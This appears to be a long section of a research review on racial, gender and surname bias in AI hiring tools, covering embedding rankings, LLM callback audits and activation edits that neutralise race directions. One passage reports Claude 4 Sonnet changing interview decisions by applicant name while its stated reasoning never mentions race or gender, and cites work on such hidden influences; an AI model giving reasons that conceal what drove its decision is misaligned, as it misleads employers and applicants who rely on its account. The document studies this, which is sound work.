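The paper reports that shortening the documents increased biased outcomes by 22.2%. This figure is for gender and is in percentage points, a rise from 63.0% of tests (17) to 85.2% (23). All six additional biased outcomes favoured women. In the tests for race, shortening the documents made results favouring Black names more common. If each name added or subtracted a fixed amount, giving it more weight by shortening the document should have strengthened the original pattern. A name's effect must therefore depend partly on the text around it.

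The name counts in the paper's appendix don't fit a simple penalty for rare names, although changing the white names reversed the result for race, which makes rarity look like the cause. The counts come from Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion tokens. The median Black woman's name occurs about 0.5 million times and the median Black man's about 1.8 million times, yet the models favoured Black women over Black men in two thirds of the tests. The white names in the main lists have a median of about 10 million, so white women's names are 20 times as frequent as Black women's, while white men's names are only 5.5 times as frequent as Black men's. If rarity were decisive, the results by race should have been more lopsided among women than among men, but they were more lopsided among men.

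The replacement names differ from the originals in more than frequency. Sarah, Jane, Luke and Grant were replaced by names such as Mildred, Ethel, Wilbert and Timmy, which may suggest an older person or a child. The list of white women's names includes Elmer, usually a man's name. The models may have responded to these associations, to frequency or to both. Holding the surname constant adds another difference, because "John Williams" occurs 643,330 times in Dolma and "Mohammad Williams" three times. To separate these explanations, researchers would need many more names and an analysis that treats each name as one observation.

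The reversal shows that the preference for white names depends on which white names the researchers choose. But distinctively Black names are rarer in American text, so a model that handles rare names badly could still keep applicants called Latisha or Dewayne from getting interviews. The cause matters because a test for stereotypes would miss this fault, and removing a "race direction" from the vectors might not fix it.

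### Repeats on commercial models

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the chi-square test on four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They used 525 synthetic résumés, 1,175 résumés from the public collection that Wilson and Caliskan used, 154 job postings, and 100 first names for each of the same four groups.

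The favoured group differed between models. Among the top 10% of synthetic résumés, Cohere's model selected white women most often in 48% of cases and Black men most often in 4%. Mistral's model selected white men most often in 73% of cases and white women most often in 5%. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that the direction of bias also reversed across generations of the language models that employers ask for a hiring verdict.

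Seshadri and colleagues also showed that the share of significant tests depends heavily on whether researchers pool job postings. When they tested each posting separately, the four groups were significantly unequal in 3.66% of cases on average, no more than chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. When they pooled the seven postings for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.68%. They attribute the rise mainly to the larger sample, which makes the same imbalance easier to detect. This is another reason not to read 85.1% as a measure of how severe the bias was.

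Their second measure, which is closer to what an applicant would experience, was how many résumés dropped out of the top of a ranking when the names were changed to those of another gender or race. On average, 46% of the top five dropped out. But changing a name to another of similar frequency from the same group displaced about as many, and replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five in Mistral's model. This is partly because a résumé in the top five often ranks there because of small details that happen to suit the model, so almost any change is likely to lower it. The synthetic résumés also resemble one another closely, and the rankings of the real ones were more stable.

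Seshadri and colleagues found that some changes to a résumé's apparent gender or race did more harm in one direction than in the other. Erratic reactions to names need not disadvantage any group, because the losses could fall on everyone equally. With Mistral's model, 63% of the men's résumés in the top five dropped out when given a woman's name, while 28% of the women's dropped out when given a man's name. When the researchers also added awards and clubs that fitted the new identity, the exclusion rate rose by 16 percentage points for changes from white to Black and by 3 points for changes from Black to white. These differences suggest that the models responded to group membership as well as to incidental changes in the text.

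Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, found smaller effects in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They ranked 100 synthetic candidates for each of five jobs and tested nine versions with added cues to characteristics such as gender, age or disability. The cues raised the average cosine similarity by only 0.0013 to 0.0074, and between 84% and 92% of the top ten kept their places. All 90 checks met the audit's thresholds.

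Two features of the design make the audit less likely to find bias. The system first reduces each résumé to a structured summary of job-related information, which may remove the cue before the embedding model processes the text. This could be a useful safeguard. The researchers also gave all 100 candidates the same cue and ranked them against one another, so the order would not have changed if the model had lowered every woman's score by the same amount. The share of candidates who keep their places therefore measures how stable the ranking is, even though the audit compares it with the four-fifths threshold. Yashwant and colleagues present the results as a worked example of their method, not as evidence about a deployed system.

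### National origin and shared words

An earlier study used real differences between résumés instead of invented names. In *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-learning-powered Automated Resume Screening*, Li, Li and Lu (2023) took 105 résumés from a collection made in Singapore (48 from Chinese applicants, 28 from Indian applicants and 29 from Malaysian applicants). They added up the Google News word2vec vectors of the words in each résumé and in each of nine job postings, three from each country. For each posting, they selected the ten most similar résumés.

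The researchers had judged in advance which résumés suited which posting. Of the résumés selected, 62% were suitable, compared with 39% for a random choice. Their fairness measure, like the four-fifths rule, divides the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's. It was 0.309 overall and 0.165 for the Indian postings alone.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to words that reveal where someone comes from. If "Shanghai" appears in both a posting and a résumé, it raises their similarity without saying anything about the applicant's skills. They therefore gave each word *t* a weight based on how evenly the groups use it:

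$$p(t) = \frac{P(t \mid d_{\min})}{P(t \mid d_{\max})}$$

A word's weight is its average frequency in the group that uses it least divided by its average frequency in the group that uses it most. "Management" has a weight of 0.966 and "finance" 0.900, but "Shanghai" has 0.144 and "India" 0.065. Multiplying each word's vector by its weight raised the overall fairness ratio to 0.782, just under four-fifths, and left the share of suitable résumés at 62%. A second version, which pushed weights below 0.4 towards zero and the others towards one, raised that share to 69% with the same fairness ratio.

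The overall ratio overstates the improvement, because imbalances in opposite directions cancel out when the postings are combined. For the Indian postings, the ratio rose only to 0.216 with the first version and 0.189 with the second. Li and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.4 because it worked best on the same nine postings, so it might do worse on new ones.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its accuracy rates for the Indian postings imply that the system selected 5 Indian, 10 Chinese and 15 Malaysian résumés. That gives a ratio of about 0.35 and contradicts the paper's explanation that these postings attracted Indian résumés. Calculated the same way, the overall ratio rises from 0.47 to 0.66 with the first version of the repair, a much smaller improvement than the paper reports.

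Even if the reported ratios are right, they don't show that a stereotype in the embedding caused the gap. A program that only counts words would also give two texts a higher similarity score if both contained "Shanghai", and Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found a national-origin bias in such a program. An embedding could add to the effect by placing "Shanghai" near "Beijing", but Li and colleagues did not compare the two methods on the same résumés.

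Down-weighting words that reveal ethnicity addresses cues that remain after an employer deletes the names. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites research in which models recovered ethnicity from anonymised résumés, mainly from the languages that applicants listed. Down-weighting those words could remove the cue, but it would also penalise Mandarin speakers who apply for a post that requires the language.

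### Training the embedding itself

A similarity ranking has no classifier to train, but training the embedding model can change which group benefits. In Wilson and Caliskan's main comparison of white and Black names, E5 was the only model that favoured Black names for any occupation. SFR, which is E5 with more training, favoured them for none. Neither developer had trained its model on hiring decisions.

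A company that trains an embedding model on its past hiring decisions can carry those decisions into its rankings. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a model trained on accepted and rejected applications, 72% of them from men. The developers normally remove gender from the résumés. When they put it back into the training data, the gender gap in the rankings widened by about 10%, although only around 15% of the résumés stated a gender. The gap widened by about 6% with a training method that used more difficult examples of unsuitable résumés.

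Employers can also add a trained scoring model on top of a fixed embedding and correct for bias there. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine embedding models this way, using biographies. All nine encoded substantial gender information, and deleting explicit gender words did not remove all of it. Training the scoring model to hide gender consistently made the results fairer on the original biographies. On biographies without gender words, the benefit depended on the embedding model.

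## Language models asked whom to interview

An employer can ask a chat model such as GPT-4o or Claude whom to interview instead of ranking résumés by similarity. Nobody has trained the model on that employer's past decisions, so if it treats two names differently, the cause is the model's training or the wording of the prompt.

Researchers test these models with the paired method that economists first used on employers. Recent tests give conflicting results about whom the models favour, partly because the researchers ask different questions.

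### Callback gaps in fourteen models

Gao and colleagues based the design of *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* on a field experiment at 108 large US companies. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model received the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, but no description of the work, and had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer a telephone interview. A second test compared men with women in 48,048 pairs.

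The table gives the gaps in callback rates in percentage points. A positive number means that white applicants or men had the higher rate, and a negative number means that Black applicants or women did. Parentheses mark gaps that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Released | Callback rate, race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
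| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | (-0.35) | -5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | -0.61 | -1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | -3.01 | -0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | (-0.16) | -0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | -0.37 | (-0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | (-0.16) | -0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | -1.04 | -2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | -0.70 | -0.41 |
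| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | -0.40 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | -1.04 | -0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | (-0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | -0.67 | -0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | -1.60 | -0.67 |

(The paper lists Claude Haiku 4.5 under October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it.)

GPT-3.5 significantly favoured both white applicants and men, and no other model significantly favoured either group. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black applicants, although the results for Gemini and Grok would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

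Most of the gaps are small. GPT-3.5 called back 91% of all applicants, so its gap of 2.12 points gives a ratio of about 0.98 between the two groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap only about a point larger among human employers, but the ratio was 0.67 because those employers called back so few applicants. The only gap in the table that would fail the four-fifths rule disadvantages men. Claude 3 Haiku called back roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men, a ratio of 0.79.

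A small gap can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. Of these, 1,382 favoured the white applicant and 1,421 the Black applicant, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs. In the rest, the name would have decided who got an interview, without consistently favouring either group.

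A model can show almost no gap between groups and still judge applicants poorly. Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms in *Fairness Is Not Enough* and found that several that appeared relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the pattern over time comes from post-training, the stage after pre-training in which models learn to avoid discriminatory replies. They think this training first reversed the bias that models had learned from human text, then brought them closer to neutrality as the methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with race gaps of +2.12, -0.61 and -0.14 in successive generations. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black applicants, and the evidence for the earlier period comes from one model.

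GPT-3.5 also accounts for another of the paper's findings, that gaps by race and gender are correlated across models, which would suggest a common cause. The correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both figures, but about -0.1 without GPT-3.5.

Results from older models also cast doubt on a turning point in 2024. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three sizes of LLaMA 2, most of which date from 2023. They combined 120 real résumés with common male and female names, or with neutral names followed by pronouns. Across all the models, women were already 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés.

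### Adding the details of a real vacancy

Gao and colleagues used one short prompt throughout. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the prompt, because earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. They used 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns, and included one of four such instructions in every prompt.

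With a plain prompt, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Although the instructions against discrimination stayed the same, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. No model showed a gap in favour of white applicants or men in any setting.

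Part of the increase could come from the models becoming more selective. Mistral Small accepted 87% of applicants with the plain prompt, which left little room for a gap, and 40% with the realistic one. If the underlying scores are roughly normal, this change alone would widen a 2-point gap to less than 4 points, so the added text must also have increased the effect of the name.

Meta's text mentions the value of people from varied backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour Black applicants. Karvonen and Marks tested this by deleting all such passages, and the gaps stayed about the same. The gaps also appeared with culture descriptions from General Motors and the software company Palantir.

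Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap in the three commercial models. The gap returned when the researchers also instructed the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. In a separate test with a less strict limit, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, citing transferable skills from twenty years of mostly military IT work. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in the military and government.

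In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such unmentioned influences. They had a language model suggest résumé features that might affect decisions, then write versions with each feature added or removed. They kept only features that significantly changed the interview rate and that the tested model gave as a reason in no more than 30% of the changed decisions. They tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's résumés and found hidden effects of gender or race in all of them. These effects all favoured women or applicants with Black names, by 2.7 to 5.1 points.

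### Scores, rankings and salaries

A model can favour women on one question and men on another. GPT-4o-mini called back women more often than men in Gao and colleagues' audit. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked it and four other models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. When assigned the role of a regular recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more on average for the male version. Across all five models and both assigned roles, regular recruiter and senior HR expert, estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version.

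Keita and colleagues also varied the wording of these versions, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women to imitate how people often describe them. In a test of 300 résumés, they gave both versions the same wording. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior role.

Gerszberg and colleagues found the same contradiction within a single study. Their models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but most offered them less money. The average pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. One possible reason is that the answer to a salary question depends partly on facts about the labour market, where men earn more. Deciding whom to interview means judging a person, which is closer to the situations in which developers train models to avoid discrimination.

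Results also depend on which groups are compared. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which leading models assessed about 361,000 invented résumés and favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Gao and colleagues' race gaps combine men and women, so an advantage for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men. Women's names also received higher scores in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), whose test was set in Japan, which suggests that the preference is not limited to American job applications. The advantage was significant in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but not in Llama 3.3 70B.

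Ranking applicants against one another can produce much larger differences between groups than scoring them one at a time. Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRE*, altered real résumés to suggest different racial groups. When GPT-4o-mini scored each résumé separately, every group's average was within 0.03 points of the unaltered résumés' average of 4.40. When it ranked five résumés at a time, one for each group, the average rank was 1.7 for Black applicants and 4.3 for Native Americans, where 1 is best. When ranking one man and one woman, GPT-4o-mini gave women the better average rank (1.25 against 1.75), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it to men (1.11 against 1.89).

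Wen and colleagues took the résumés in each ranking from different people, so some of the difference may reflect the résumés themselves. Models also tend to prefer an option because of its place in a list. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and preferences for a place in the list were as influential as the demographic effects the audit set out to measure. An employer who asks a model for a ranking therefore needs to ask again with the applicants in a different order.

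### What association tests would have predicted

When asked whom to interview, GPT-3.5 favours white applicants and men, as the associations that WEAT found in word embeddings would suggest. Most newer models favour the opposite groups, so an auditor who relied on association tests would get the direction of their bias wrong.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found a slight preference for women and non-white applicants. Like Gao and colleagues, they hypothesize that post-training causes this preference. To test this, researchers would have to compare the same model's hiring decisions before and after post-training.

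The associations may still affect which jobs a model picks women for. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each job, the model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". The share of choices that went to the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Extreme figures like these are hard to interpret because a model that usually picks the first or last option would also produce them.

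The models tended to choose men for construction work and women for personal care. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose the woman for half of the job advertisements. Even then, between 21% and 38% of the women's recommendations would have had to move to other occupations to match the men's distribution. Most models also recommended women for lower-paid jobs. The pay gap was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and 57% for Ministral, while Llama 3 recommended women for better-paid jobs.

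The overall level of a bias and its variation between occupations can therefore have different causes. A model may favor women overall but favor them less for engineering than for nursing. A WEAT score for occupations measures only the differences between jobs, and an audit that reports one average gap misses them.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared an association test with decisions more directly. They wrote 20 advertisements with words such as "competitive" and 20 with words such as "collaborative". Six small open models then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to an otherwise identical man or woman. Women scored 6.72 for the competitive advertisements and 7.53 for the collaborative ones. Men scored 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not significant. A WEAT-style test gave a result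 in the same direction, with the competitive advertisements closer to male words and effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kitahara and Yamaguchi ran the association test on two embedding models, not on the six models that gave the ratings. The advertisements also described different jobs, such as regional director and patient care coordinator. Women's scores still differed by 0.69 when the researchers removed the job titles, so the titles alone do not explain the result. However, the descriptions may have revealed the kind of job.

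The wording of the advertisement also changed the gap between Black and white candidates. When advertisements welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, the models gave Black candidates an average of 8.45 and white candidates 7.16. When advertisements for the same job titles emphasised cultural fit and tradition, the averages were 6.25 and 6.16. Karvonen and Marks had found that deleting the passages about diversity made little difference, but they signalled race through names, whereas Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated it outright. A single measurement of word associations, made without the prompt, could not predict both the 1.29-point advantage for Black candidates under the first wording and the 0.09-point advantage under the second.

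### Finding race inside a model

Paired tests show that a name changed a decision, but not how. To investigate how, researchers can alter the model's *activations*, the vectors it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. If changing one part of the activations changes the decision, that part has a causal role.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, applied this method to two small open models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented short profiles of applicants for university places and jobs. Each job profile listed a name, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals. Each name suggested one of four racial groups.

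In relative terms, Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants to university, and LLaMA hired 60% more Asian than white applicants. In the detailed results, Gemma admitted 62% of white and 49.8% of Black applicants. Google released Gemma in 2024, and it also hired white applicants more often than Black ones, so even the race gaps do not all follow Gao and colleagues' timeline. Nguyen and Tan deliberately looked for prompts that led the models to treat the groups differently, so the figures do not measure how common such gaps are.

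The inequality score compares a model's decisions on one set of qualifications under all four groups' names. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. If a model always gives the four applicants the same answer, the score is 0. If it always accepts two and rejects two, the score is 50.

Instructions to be fair did not help. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma not to discriminate, its inequality score for hiring rose from 8.6 to 20.3. When they told it that affirmative action should play no part, the score fell to zero because Gemma rejected everyone. LLaMA accepted nearly everyone under most of the instructions. An auditor who looked only at the inequality score would have mistaken these blanket decisions for improvements.

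To find where the models represent race, the researchers used a method called *distributed alignment search*. Suppose Gemma admits Scott, who has a grade average of 3.46, but would reject the same application under the name Deandre. The researchers run Scott's application and a different one from Deandre, who has much lower grades. They then replace part of Scott's vector with the corresponding part of Deandre's:

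$$H'(t) = P_R^{\perp} H(t) + P_R H(s)$$

Here *H(t)* is the vector for Scott's application and *H(s)* is the vector for Deandre's. *P*<sub>R</sub> picks out the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace *R* (a set of directions), and *P*<sub>R</sub><sup>⊥</sup> picks out the rest. If *R* contains race and nothing about grades, Gemma should now treat the application as if Deandre had Scott's grades, and reject it. Training adjusts *R* so that the edited model gives the expected answer as often as possible. On new examples, the edit produced the expected answer up to 85% of the time for Gemma and about 72% for LLaMA, compared with about 50% for guessing.

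The subspace is large, spanning 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma's vectors. The search is for whatever reproduces the effect of changing a name, which may include social class or the name's rarity, so calling the result a "race subspace" somewhat overstates what the method shows.

### Averaging race and its side effects

After finding the subspace, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in it with the average over all the groups and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The table shows the percentage of applicants the models accepted.

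| Model and decision | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, university | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| Gemma, university, race averaged | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma, job | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Gemma, job, race averaged | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| LLaMA, job | 83.0 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 50.0 |
| LLaMA, job, race averaged | 19.8 | 68.8 | 54.5 | 84.5 |

Averaging reduced Gemma's inequality score by 57% for university places and 38% for jobs, although white applicants went from the highest acceptance rate to the lowest for university places. Averaging failed in LLaMA's hiring decisions, where the inequality score rose from 26.8 to 37.8 and the order of the groups reversed.

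Deleting the subspace worked even better for Gemma's university decisions, with a reduction of 81%. In hiring, however, it made Gemma reject everyone, as did deleting 500 random dimensions. A large edit can damage the model's ability to make the decision.

The subspace that Nguyen and Tan found with university applications also reduced Gemma's inequality in hiring, from 7.3 to 2.7. But when they presented the same university applications as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging within the subspace lowered the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. LLaMA's subspaces did not transfer usefully to any other setting. An employer who repaired a model this way would have to retest it after every change to the prompt.

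### Moving race and gender to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used a simpler edit that transferred better. They began with invented decision scenarios, unrelated to the résumés in their tests, that mention people of different races and genders. For each layer, they averaged the activations for white people and for Black people separately. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction *u* for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

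For each direction, they then calculated a neutral value *b*, halfway between the two groups' average positions. During a hiring decision, they moved every activation vector *v* to that value:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \left( \langle v, u_d \rangle - b_d \right) u_d$$

The sum covers race and gender, and ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the vector's position along the direction *u*. Suppose white people average 3 along the race direction and Black people average 1, so the neutral value is 2. Résumés at 2.7 and 1.2 would both move to 2. The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues would set both to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally computes. In preliminary tests, doing so left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

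The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The researchers also ran a test that replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, the models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Moving the race direction to the midpoint largely removed this gap too, even though the direction came from text without college cues.

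One reason for the better transfer may be that Karvonen and Marks changed one direction for each attribute at every layer and every word, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at a single point. Karvonen and Marks also used larger models, with 12 to 27 billion weights instead of 2 or 3 billion. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. With the realistic prompt, it also raised that Gemma model's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this 13.5-point rise is too large for that. Even if the gaps by race and gender had both been 12 points, and the edit had raised everyone to the level of the most favoured group, the average would have risen by only 12 points.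 The edit must also have made the model more lenient. Employers who use GPT-4o or Claude through an online service cannot apply the edit, because it requires access to the model's activations.

### Knowledge of race and stereotypes about race

If editing a model's representation of race removes a gap in hiring, the model's decision depended on something it had inferred about the applicant's race, but this does not show that it used a stereotype. One hypothetical model might associate Black applicants with lower competence and mark them down for it. Another might have no such association, but have learned from its developers to favour groups that face discrimination. Setting the representation of race to a midpoint would close the gap in both models, because neither could act on a difference it no longer represents.

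The edit could also remove a stereotype along with the knowledge. Karvonen and Marks found their race direction by comparing average activations, so that direction includes anything that differs consistently between the two groups. If a model represents Black people as less wealthy, for example, some of that difference may lie along the same direction. They say they aimed to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, and they note that the edited model may still associate nurses with caregiving.

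Neither pair of researchers showed that a stereotype caused the gap. To do so, they would have had to change the stereotype while leaving the model's information about race intact. They could have found a direction for competence in the model's representations, measured how far a Black or white name moves a résumé along it, and cancelled only that movement. If the gap closed while the model could still identify the applicants' race, the association with competence would be the likely cause. If the gap stayed, the model would be using race in some other way.

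The direction of the gaps gives some indirect evidence about their cause. The models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black applicants, which a stereotype of those applicants as less competent can't explain. Possible explanations include a learned tendency to compensate for discrimination and a more favourable association that WEAT's lists of pleasant and unpleasant words don't measure.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict the gaps by breaking the models' activations down into features and finding those that most influenced the answer to a plain prompt. Models in which more of these features concerned race or gender seemed to develop larger gaps with realistic prompts. This measure would be a more useful warning than a WEAT score because it captures what affects the decision. But the researchers had few models and many possible ways to run the analysis, and they could not reliably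 predict which instructions against discrimination would fail.

In Nguyen and Tan's experiments, Gemma admitted white applicants to university most often when names suggested race, but least often when the researchers left out the name and stated the applicant's race. In the second case, it admitted 19% of white applicants, compared with 57% of Black and 71% of Latino applicants. Averaging within the subspace the researchers had found from names raised the rate for white applicants to 69% and greatly reduced the inequality, although averaging the whole vector worked almost as well. A fixed stereotype about white applicants would not explain the reversal.

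## Surname stereotypes and selection decisions measured in the same models

Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested word associations and job recommendations in different models, so their results can't show whether the models with the strongest stereotypes also make the most unequal decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026), by a researcher at Project AWARE, reports both measurements for the same eight models. Most of the models strongly associated certain Chilean surnames with high status, but those surnames made almost no difference to their decisions. An earlier study of older models found that associations do predict decisions.

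### Two association tests and 192 profiles

In Santiago, a surname can indicate social class. Earlier research on more than four million residents found that some surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods. The 2026 study used ten surnames associated with the elite in these neighbourhoods, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no particular status. The rare surnames served as a control, because elite surnames also tend to be unusual and a model might react only to their rarity.

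In the forced association test, the model had to divide 100 points among outcomes ranked by status. One prompt was about the prestige of a person's university, and another was about the type of secondary school they attended. The score was the average number of points the model gave to high-status outcomes. A second version let the model answer that a surname does not give enough information.

To test decisions, the researcher generated 192 profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, which a fixed formula turned into a reference score. Every model scored each profile without a name, with an elite surname and with a common surname. These paired tests used 576 of the 1,032 prompts per model. The rest covered the association tests and variations on the decisions.

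The table shows the difference between elite and common surnames in each model. The last column gives the result of an equivalence test.

| Model | Association, points | Decision, score points | Decision, standard deviations | Equivalent within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | -0.010 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.052 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | -0.068 | -0.002 | Yes |
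| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | -1.365 | -0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.536 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | -0.026 | -0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.146 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | -1.266 | -0.034 | No |

The association was significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. Elite surnames received significantly more high-status points than rare surnames in all eight models, so rarity does not explain the result.

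When the models could decline to answer, Gemini inferred status from every elite surname and declined for all other surnames. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek and Qwen declined every time, although Mini and Qwen had shown strong associations in the forced test.

### How small the decision effects are

A small or noisy study can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not show that a model treats two groups alike. An equivalence test assumes that there is a difference large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. The researcher set the largest difference that would be too small to matter at 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. Two one-sided tests checked whether the data ruled out a true difference above +0.10 and one below -0.10. At the usual 5% level, a model passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits.

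Five models passed, although Qwen did so narrowly, with the upper end of its interval at about 0.099 based on the published figures. The two GPT models failed because their results varied too much. Llama failed because its interval extends beyond the margin, although its estimate lies just inside it. Llama was also the only model with a significant difference (*p* = 0.04). With eight models, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about one in three.

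The standard deviation behind the 0.10 figure must be the spread of scores across different profiles. Llama's difference of 0.146 points equals 0.095 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 1.5 points. The same calculation gives about 1.2 points for DeepSeek and 26 for Claude. The confidence intervals imply that the differences between two copies of the same profile varied less, by about 1 point for Llama and 3 for Claude. Llama and DeepSeek used a much narrower scale than the other models, as if scoring out of 10 instead of 100.

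The spread of scores across profiles is a sensible unit for measuring shifts in score, because an applicant's chances depend on the size of a shift relative to the distance to competitors. If scores follow a normal distribution and the employer takes the top 10%, an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations makes the ratio of the groups' selection rates 0.84. The ratio falls to four-fifths at roughly the top 3%, so a model could pass the equivalence test and still fail the four-fifths rule at a very selective employer. The actual estimates are smaller. Qwen's 0.031, the largest among the models that passed, would raise a selection rate of 10% to 10.6%.

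The invented profiles may also differ more from one another than real applicants for a post do, in which case the same number of points would matter more in practice. For Claude, the margin of 0.10 corresponds to about 2.6 points. If real applicants' scores had a standard deviation of only 10 points, an advantage of that size would raise a selection rate of 10% to about 15%. The conclusion about Claude would still hold, because its 95% interval ends at 0.53 points. Qwen's interval ends at 1.93 points, and an advantage that large would raise the rate to almost 14%.

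Averages can hide large changes to individual scores. GPT-5.4 Nano's confidence interval implies that the score differences between two copies of a profile had a standard deviation of about 40 points, with no consistent direction. Some of this must be random variation between runs, but nobody knows how much. The researcher had planned to repeat prompts and to test the models in English, but cancelled both checks because spending had reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how names affect the résumé summaries that language models write. It looks for effects at the extremes of the distribution because comparing averages can miss them.

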